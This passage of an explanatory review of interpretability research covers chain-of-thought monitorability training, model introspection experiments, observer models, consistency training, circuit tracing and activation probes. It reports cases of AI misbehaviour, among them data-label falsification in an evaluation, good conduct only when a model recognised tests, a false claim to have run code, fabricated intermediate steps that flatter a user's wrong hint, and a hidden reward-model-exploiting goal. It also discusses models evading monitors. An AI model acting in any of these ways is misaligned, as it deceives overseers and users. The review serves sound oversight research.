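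Both models were following instructions, so these results show Astra's abilities rather than its tendencies. When AISI simulated safety research without asking for sabotage, it found none. In another simulated research task, which the evaluation organisation Apollo Research ran, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra often wrote that it might be in a test, and Apollo doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence either way.

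### Training for more informative reasoning

If training can make reasoning less informative, it may also be able to make it more so. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), by Anwar, Bakker, Louizos and Krueger, proposes an extra stage of training for this purpose. Write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought and O for the output. The aim is to maximise

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

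which is how much the chain reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output, if the reader has already seen the prompt. Computing it requires no human labels and no monitor, so the model gets no reward for satisfying a monitor.

In practice, the model writes several chains and outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers calculate how probable each output is after each chain. Suppose a model sometimes solves a coding problem and sometimes fakes the result. If it writes only that it will now write the function in every chain, the chains are interchangeable and score zero. If it mentions the faking in the chains that lead to faked results, each output is much more probable after its own chain than after the others.

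The researchers cap the reward so that chains that are already informative gain nothing from further improvement, which concentrates training on the least informative ones. They apply the reward only to the chain's tokens, and they apply a separate term, limiting how far the model's behaviour can drift, only to the output tokens. Without this separation, the model could presumably earn the reward by giving more predictable answers instead of writing more informative reasoning.

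In a post about the paper, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report results on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. One had learned to compress its chains of thought, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. The paper's training method improved monitorability in all three. In models without these problems, it helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses from the chain of thought, and it increased the chain's influence on the final answer.

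But the objective rewards a chain of thought for predicting the output, and a chain can do that without explaining the output, as in the triangle problem with a false statement in the prompt. This kind of training should therefore help an overseer predict what a model is about to do more than it helps them understand why.

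## What models can report about their own decisions

The most direct way to find out why a model did something is to ask it. The model explains its decision after making it, but it has an advantage over an outside observer because the same weights produce both the decision and the explanation, and the activations behind the decision may still be in the cache. Researchers have tested whether models use this advantage and whether training helps.

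### Two conditions for introspection

A model's report about itself counts as introspection if it meets two conditions. The state it describes has to cause the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The report also has to be more accurate than anything an outsider could work out from the same transcript, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel in themselves but can only infer in others from their expression or what they say.

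A correct report can fail both conditions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions a model that accurately calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to. The model doesn't have to inspect its architecture to say this, and anyone who knows about chatbots could say the same.

It is less clear whether a model introspects when it reports its temperature, a setting that makes the software more or less likely to draw improbable tokens. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had a model write a sentence and then say whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a lightweight form of introspection because the temperature had helped cause the answer. But the software applies the temperature after the model has finished its computation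 for each token, so the model can detect it only from the text, which others can read too. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) repeated the test and found that models judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

Lindsey's definition excludes such cases by requiring the state to influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. It also requires the model to represent that it is in the state before saying so. For example, a model stimulated to say "love" and then asked what it was thinking about might answer "I am thinking about love" only because "love" had become the most likely word to finish the sentence. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether models meet this second requirement.

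### Planting a concept in the activations

A report about an internal state is hard to check if nobody knows what the state is. In experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey addressed this by creating the state himself. For each of 50 words, he recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about [word]", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a direction that represented the concept. He told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. A response counted as a success only if it reported detecting a thought before mentioning the word and then named the right concept.

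Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. An outsider reading the prompt could not have told that the concept was, for example, constellations, so the successes meet both conditions. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was the ocean, the model denied detecting anything and then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

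Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses but named the right concept in only 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

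Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They argue that a model names the right concept mainly because the injection also makes it more likely to talk about that concept, and Qwen did name the concept much less often when they stopped the injection before its reply began. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which a real signal comes with a made-up story about its content. The detection rates also need some caution, because at one layer and strength where detection seemed genuine, the injections led Qwen to say in 29% of coherent responses that it felt as though it had hands.

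Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing reports about decisions. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that it was checking its earlier activations and not just whether the word fitted the conversation. The result also shows that a report can depend on the model's internal state and still be wrong, since the model had not chosen the word in either case. Participants in the card-trick experiment also accepted choices they had not made, but without any comparable intervention in their brains.

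### Reporting learned preferences

An explanation of a decision has to identify what drove it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instilled measurable preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by training them on choices made by 100 imaginary agents. One agent, Macbeth, always chose between two condos that differed in five features, such as ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight between −100 and +100, and each agent chose the option with the higher weighted total. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

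Plunkett and colleagues had each model make new choices and, in separate conversations, state how heavily it weighted each feature. The stated weights correlated with the weights estimated from its choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models, without the training, were asked for the same weights, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were not in the conversation.

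Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the roughly 0.80 they cite from Morris and colleagues' work on people. The training also improved reports about choices made on behalf of characters the models had never been trained to imitate, such as choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean. GPT-4o's correlation on these choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71. An outsider might guess many of those weights too, so this is better evidence that the skill transfers than that it depends on privileged access.

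The results with random weights meet the second condition, because an outsider could not have worked out the weights from the conversation, but they may not meet the first. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to prefer high ceilings may also have taught it, separately, to say that it prefers them. The training would then have caused both the preference and the report, without either causing the other. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes settling such cases by checking whether the model uses the same internal computation to make the decision and to report on it.

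### Following a rule without being able to state it

Stating five weights is easier than describing a series of steps. In early 2026, researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks in a single forward pass, then asked them to explain their moves and the rules. Two of the tasks were chess puzzles and sorting numbers. The third was an invented game on a four-by-four checkerboard, where each player has one piece that moves one square at a time and can capture only from squares of one colour. In the fourth, the model had to use one table to turn two symbols into numbers, subtract the smaller number from the larger, and use a second table to turn the result into a colour. The instructions never mentioned the subtraction.

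Both models got better at all four tasks, but their explanations of chess and the invented game did not improve to match. Llama typically made up rules for the game, while gpt-oss-20b continued to say it didn't know them. Both could often explain that they were sorting numbers in increasing order, but that is the most obvious guess. In an earlier version of the table task, which used addition, a model often stated the rule correctly, but the researchers found that it had guessed addition about as often before any training.

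These were small models with narrow training, and they often did notably worse when a task changed slightly, so larger models may do better. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) nevertheless found a similar problem with knowledge models had acquired in ordinary training. It compared 21 open models' answers about grammar with the probabilities they gave to sentences. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, any advantage models had in reporting on themselves was largely due to similarities between models.

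### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Developers could train models to explain themselves better, but they need correct explanations to train on. The usual solution is to plant a hint whose effect they can measure. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) run a model on a question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. A second model reads the reasoning the first model gave with the hint and predicts its answer without the hint. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful and becomes a training example. If not, the first model rewrites its reasoning to say that the hint influenced it, until the prediction is right or ten attempts have failed.

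This resembles grading a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's rule forbids, except that it rewards the model for admitting an influence, not for looking innocent. The score for detecting the influence of hints rose by 35 points, but the accuracy of predictions on more general changes to a question, such as asking for the most instead of the least, rose by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one.

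The gap is unsurprising, because a model trained with a single planted hint only has to learn when to report that the hint affected its answer, whereas on general questions it has to convey how it thinks about a subject. Hase and Potts also chose general questions where the model's answer would be hard for the second model to predict. A large improvement with hints is weak evidence that a model can explain its behaviour in general. It also doesn't show that the model has privileged access, because the reward depends only on what another model can predict from the text.

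### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE, their system for investigating odd behaviour with edited prompts, to train models on more varied causes. After a model responds to a prompt, they ask it whether a particular edit to the prompt would change some feature of its response. For Gemma's coding error, they would ask whether renaming "max" and "min" would change its description of the range. They find the correct answer, yes or no, by making the edit and running the model again. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

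This skill transferred further, with both models improving on questions about new behaviours, on conversations from an automated testing tool not used in training, and on questions about planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. On the new behaviours, both trained models came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts without access to the models' activations. In practice, however, Qwen3.5-397B still rarely admitted an influence. When a user's opinion had changed its verdict on a moral question, it said so 11% of the time, up from zero.

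The models only matched an outsider, which suggests that they were making good guesses about behaviour, not reading their own states. Karvonen and colleagues tested this directly with a method from *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about Qwen, then trained both on questions about Llama. Since both models learn from the same examples, one with privileged access to its own states should predict itself better than the other model can, but neither did.

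Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which would be more useful because an explanation can reveal a cause nobody has thought of. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but they misled strong models because they were confident, specific and often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studied models without such training, had found instead that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks, because that study had models classify data from tables, while their own looked at mistakes and oddities in ordinary conversations.

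### Conflicting evidence on privileged access

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does find privileged access. It trained models to describe what their internal features respond to, what would happen if someone replaced part of their activations, and how removing part of the input would affect the answer. On all three tasks, a model explained itself better than other models explained it, even when they were more capable. One of the tests used hints and the same two models as the test by Karvonen and colleagues, who are not sure why their result differs. The advantage may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned the general patterns in its behaviour, which takes longer when the questions are more varied.

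*Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests the first condition. A model's behaviour can change while it is learning to explain itself, so its explanations could describe either its old behaviour or its new one. The researchers varied the share of training explanations that matched the model's current behaviour. When at least 70% matched, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or less, they fitted neither. Explanations that follow a change in the model must depend on something in the current model, not just on memorised descriptions.

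Models may have only limited access to how they make decisions. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model can predict its own answer by working it out internally and then reporting a property of it. Similarly, a model asked whether removing a hint would change its answer might answer the question again without the hint. This would let it predict its own behaviour better than other models could, and its predictions would change as its behaviour changed. But the model would be running a counterfactual test on itself, not observing how it reached its original answer.

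Training can also make a model's self-reports more accurate by making its behaviour easier to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' self-reports on a test of discrimination became more accurate after the models were trained to predict themselves. But predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models also became more accurate, because the training had made each model's behaviour more typical. Only the improvement in self-reports beyond the improvement in those predictions counts as better self-knowledge.

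### An observer that shares the model's weights

The strongest practical results come from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), whose method adds a third role, the observer, to the usual user and assistant. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it in the third person. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked, but the observer identified the claim as false. Because the roles are separate, developers can reward the observer only for accuracy, not for pleasing the user.

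The researchers first trained an observer for Qwen3.6-27B on two kinds of question. For the first kind, they sampled five responses to a prompt and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a question and answer about them. The observer had to answer the question before seeing any of the responses. For the second kind, they gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, and asked the observer to explain the resulting style without seeing the instruction. A second stage of training added questions about edited prompts, generated with CHIVE, and taught the observer to reason before answering.

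They then tested it on kinds of misbehaviour it had not seen in training, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on code. These are the average AUROC scores when each method had to answer immediately:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant reports on itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
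| Activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The gap between the first and last rows, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access, probably overstates the advantage. The two outside models did much worse than another outside model with no training on these data, so something other than lack of access must have held them back. The gap between the observer and that model is only about 0.08, and it disappeared when both reasoned before answering (0.823 and 0.822). The cheating test also had only 40 cases.

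The researchers ask whether the observer introspects or has just learned to model the assistant's behaviour. The training data don't settle this, because every correct answer came from what the assistant visibly did. The observer never sees the hidden instructions it is asked about, so those questions even reward inferring the cause from the response. The tests also required only yes-or-no judgements, so they don't show whether the observer can explain a decision in its own words.

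Training the observer also improved the assistant. The score rose from 0.776 to 0.892 when users asked the retrained assistant follow-up questions. The cause is unclear, but the result means that changes to one role can affect the other. The researchers therefore advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which might learn to evade the observer.

### Consistency as a training goal

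Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general goal, which is to train models to be consistent with themselves. Ordinary training scores each response separately. They would also score sets of related responses, including a model's description of its behaviour alongside examples of that behaviour. In the simplest case, a function φ is 0 if the description fits the examples and −1 if it doesn't. Training then maximises

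L(θ) + λ E[φ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, L is the ordinary training objective, E[φ] is the average consistency score, and λ sets how much consistency counts. A developer can often compute φ without knowing the right answer to any question, because the model's behaviour provides the standard for judging its description. The model could therefore learn to describe itself in areas where nobody has written correct explanations.

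But a model's explanation can be consistent with its choices without naming their cause. Suppose a model that screens job applications says it chooses the candidate with more experience. If the more experienced candidate is also the older one in every test, the model will get a perfect consistency score even if it is choosing by age. To separate experience from age, the tests have to include pairs in which the younger candidate has more experience. The consistency score is therefore only as informative as the counterfactual tests behind it.

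A model can also become consistent by changing its behaviour to match its description. If it chose applicants by age but reported choosing by experience, training could make it choose by experience. Pres and colleagues call this self-alignment and list it as a separate use of their method. It might be a good outcome for the applicants. The description would then be true of later decisions but still false of the earlier ones that someone had asked the model to explain.

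Pres and colleagues also warn of degenerate solutions, in which a model gets a high consistency score through useless behaviour. For example, a model that refuses every request and says that it always refuses is perfectly consistent. They recommend combining consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. Either should prevent blanket refusals, but neither would detect the screening model's reliance on age, because that model can be helpful and stay close to its original behaviour while giving the wrong reason for its choices.

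## Tracing a decision through the model's internal parts

A model's account of its own decision may be only a good guess. Someone who has the weights can instead try to follow the computation that led to the decision. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a method for doing this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

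### Finding units that a person can read

The obvious units to follow are neurons, the individual numbers that each MLP computes on the way to its output. For years most researchers thought neurons were too hard to interpret for this, because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts.

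A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to undo this packing. It turns an activation x into a long list of features f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x)

x̂ = W_dec f

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers adjust the weights W_enc and W_dec until this quantity is small across a large body of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

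The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second grows when many features are active at once, and λ sets its weight. If training goes well, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. A researcher identifies that thing by reading the passages in which the feature is most active, then labels the feature, for example "Texas".

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, rather than rebuilding an activation. Imitating the MLP in this way makes it possible to calculate how strongly one feature affects another. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of all the later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

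### From a prompt to a graph

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether Haiku first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the sentence.

Researchers first replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder's features. The features don't perfectly reproduce the MLPs' outputs, so the researchers add error nodes to supply the difference. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. The activations and output then match the original model's exactly, but only on the one prompt being studied.

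With everything else fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and the words of the prompt. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is how active the source is and w(s→t) is how strongly it pushes the target on this prompt. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5 (both numbers invented), it contributes 2. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, leading back from one output token to the prompt.

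Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so a researcher groups nodes with similar roles, such as several features about Texas, into one "supernode". No automatic method did this well enough, so the grouping depends on human judgement.

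In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku seems to use both the two-step inference and a shortcut.

So far this is only a hypothesis about Haiku, because the graph describes the substitute. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues set the features in each group to a negative multiple of their normal activity in Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

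The swap is more convincing than the suppression because the graph predicted which new answer the swap would produce, while damaging almost any important part of a model will change its answer. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look. The procedure holds the layers before a chosen point fixed, so the effects in those layers automatically agree with the graph. The researchers also usually tried several such points and reported the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in what the model writes.

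### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, two groups of features work in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

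Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers also traced how Haiku produced the answer 95 in this conversation, in case the new wording had changed its method, and found the same features as before.

Suppression experiments support the two-path account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 plus 9. The match may be partly luck, because suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas the last digit of 6 plus 6 would have made the answer 92.

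The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active outside explicit arithmetic problems, for example in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Haiku therefore uses the calculation described by the label in quite different settings, which makes it much less likely that the researchers were reading a pattern into a single example.

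Haiku's explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, but it is wrong about how Haiku added them, because the graph contains a rough estimate that the explanation doesn't mention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that nobody described. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly explained their choice of stockings with reasons that anyone might give.

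### Working backwards from a hint

In the other case, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate this cosine directly. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4, which was wrong. Haiku wrote out a solution that gave the cosine as 0.8, which multiplied by 5 gives 4.

The graph for the 8 in "0.8" shows that Haiku worked backwards from the user's hint. Features for the 4 in the hint and the upcoming multiplication by 5 feed into a feature for 4 divided by 5, which promotes 0.8. Haiku calculated the value the cosine would need for the user to be right and presented it as the actual cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8.

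Lindsey and colleagues also changed the number in the hint, and Haiku's written solution consistently ended at the new number. When they varied the hint on a problem Haiku could solve, which required the square root of 0.64, Haiku gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

Changing the hint is a counterfactual test that anyone could run without seeing the activations. It establishes that the hint drove the answer but, as with Davidson's climber, leaves open how the cause led to the result. The graph shows that Haiku divided the hint by 5 to invent a middle step, when it could equally have made up a cosine and switched to the user's number at the end.

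In a third version, Haiku got no hint and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so Haiku was apparently guessing. This is weaker evidence than the backwards division, because the graph is incomplete and could have left out a real calculation.

In the hint case, the graph doesn't show why Haiku attended to the user's number, because that depends on attention patterns that the method holds fixed. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find, and admit that an auditor looking for unknown problems would have a harder job.

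### Present in the activations, or used

A probe requires far fewer resources than a graph. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) use "internal monologue" to mean the sequence of activations a model produces while it writes its chain of thought. They trained probes to predict, from the prompt and the reasoning, whether a model's final answer would be harmful or its solution to a maths problem would be wrong. They tested seven open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters.

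They ran the probe at every token, which gives a curve they call a probe trajectory. A probe that saw only the latest token was useless for this, since its reading jumped by an average of 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, from one token to the next. They therefore let the probe keep the highest value so far of each number it extracts:

z_t = max(z₁, z₂, …, z_t)

This raised the average AUROC for predicting harmful answers from 72.0% to 92.5%. Language models that made the same prediction by reading the chain of thought scored between 66.0% and 87.8%.

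The researchers also trained a second classifier on the shape of the curve, using features such as its trend, its volatility and where it ended. In the 34 combinations of model and data where the single reading scored below 70%, the second classifier improved the score by 21.7 points on average. The most important feature was where the curve ended for harmful answers, and its volatility for wrong maths solutions. In maths, the first 5% or so of the reasoning was enough for almost the best score. Maths was harder overall, though, and a classifier trained on one set of problems often gave no benefit on another.

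The most useful test for an overseer is whether the probes can detect harmful answers that follow innocent-looking reasoning, and the reverse. Such mismatches made up 3% to 12% of cases. At a 5% false alarm rate, the probes caught roughly 40% of them, and using the whole curve gave no reliable improvement. The probes would be worthwhile as a second check, but they would still miss most mismatches.

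None of this shows that the model used the information the probe found. A probe is trained to find any pattern in the activations that correlates with the outcome, whether or not that pattern affects the outcome. Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. The topic will leave traces in the activations, and requests on that topic may often get harmful answers. A probe could then predict harm by recognising the topic, even if the model decides whether to comply in some other way. This is likely because later layers need not read everything that earlier layers write to the residual stream.

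To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change it and see what happens. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models. Developers use reward models to score responses during training. The biases included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training had also penalised the model for mentioning these biases, so asking it was unlikely to help.

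One feature represented the idea of these biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues that the researchers tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the dialogue format. Because the feature was active in every dialogue, its presence doesn't show which replies it influenced.

Suppressing this and related features affected different behaviours differently. The chance that the model would start a verse about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the share of continuations that told the user to call the emergency services about crimes fell from 42% to 6%, and the share that urged them to vote fell from 56% to zero. When the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, the graph showed that other routes contributed more to that choice than the bias features did, but suppressing the features still changed its answer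 to "vegetables".

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and each describes only a small part of what the model was doing.

Much of the rest is in the error nodes. The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a small 18-layer model on transcoder features alone, with no error nodes to correct it, its top next-token prediction matched the original model's on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. An error node has effects in the graph, but nobody can tell what it represents or what caused it. For example, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for password-stealing software. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly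 all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

The graphs leave out attention altogether. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers B. According to the graph, this answer comes from a feature that responds to text following "(b)". That explains how the letter reached the output but not how Haiku identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues looked further and found features that mark the correct option. They showed that these features matter but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

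The graphs also show only active features, and sometimes the important fact is that a feature is inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default and switch off when it recognises a famous name. If it recognises a name but has no other information about the person, they may still switch off, and Haiku then makes up an answer. A graph of that answer would omit the features that should have prevented it, unless a researcher thought to add them.

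Even an accurate transcoder might reach the right activations in a different way from the model. In a puzzle matching cities with countries, a transcoder with separate features for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced them to one layer, which is easier to read but hides any exchange between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" along the way.

Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can usually understand a graph in one to two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives a figure of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Because the method misses so much, Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

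### Long reasoning and agents

Each graph explains one token, so a 5,000-token chain of thought would need 5,000 graphs. At one to two hours each, reading them would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours. AI agents can do some of this work, but the number of graphs isn't the only difficulty.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that its interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team was disappointed with the progress of this work, including its own. It wrote that most existing techniques struggle when large models act as agents and reason at length, which is the behaviour that now matters most. It also saw no sign that the approximation error of sparse autoencoders and similar dictionaries was going away.

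A companion post by Google DeepMind explains why long reasoning is hard to trace. The software picks a token at random between one forward pass and the next, and the connections in a graph are calculated with derivatives, which can't be taken through a random draw. When a model writes "wait", the word is an output of one pass and an input to all the later ones, and it's hard to capture both roles in one circuit. Experiments are also harder, because if researchers let the model rewrite a passage, it may go off in a different direction, and if they edit the passage themselves, the result may be unlike the model's own writing.

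The team nevertheless considers the problem tractable. One suggestion is to rerun the model from before and after each sentence, much as Du and colleagues did, to find the few sentences that change the outcome. Researchers could then study only the forward passes that produced those sentences. The team had not yet worked out how to do this without losing something important.

Google DeepMind's other complaint is about how researchers judge their tools. Its team spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders more accurate, but learned more from trying them on practical tasks. For example, the team had expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. In a separate case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour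 rose from zero to about 8%. The best tool for suppressing it was a steering direction taken from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

The team still values them for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as that Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. Using them for discovery seems reasonable, because a probe or a steering direction requires a researcher to name the property in advance, and researchers often can't name the cause when a model does something strange.

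### Whether neurons were readable all along

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders exist because researchers thought they couldn't read neurons directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these researchers had misread the evidence. He had earlier helped develop the study of individual neurons at OpenAI. One famous piece of evidence was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier...* (2026) reports Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape that both share.

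Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames mostly on flaws in the architecture and on poor tools. In a model with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of them are. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis, and results from an image model are only indirect evidence about language models.

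Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's research blog. They looked at both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", as in the program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

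The case for neurons also depends on how few of them matter at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the most weakly active neurons in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of the model chosen for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

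The same researcher then applied that limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token grew about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share to someone drawing a graph, because each neuron adds a node to read.

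Earlier comparisons also gave conflicting results. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features were substantially better than neurons on every measure they used, including how well a language model could interpret them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons were as sparse as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits through the neurons directly. The teams may disagree partly because they count different things as readable. A neuron can look incoherent when judged by the texts that activate it but simple when judged by the word it promotes.

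Some researchers are unpersuaded. According to the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) accepts much of Goodfire's evidence but questions whether it would hold for unfamiliar prompts. This matters because researchers look inside a model mainly to explain unexpected behaviour, and neurons that seem dispensable on ordinary text might be important for a strange request.

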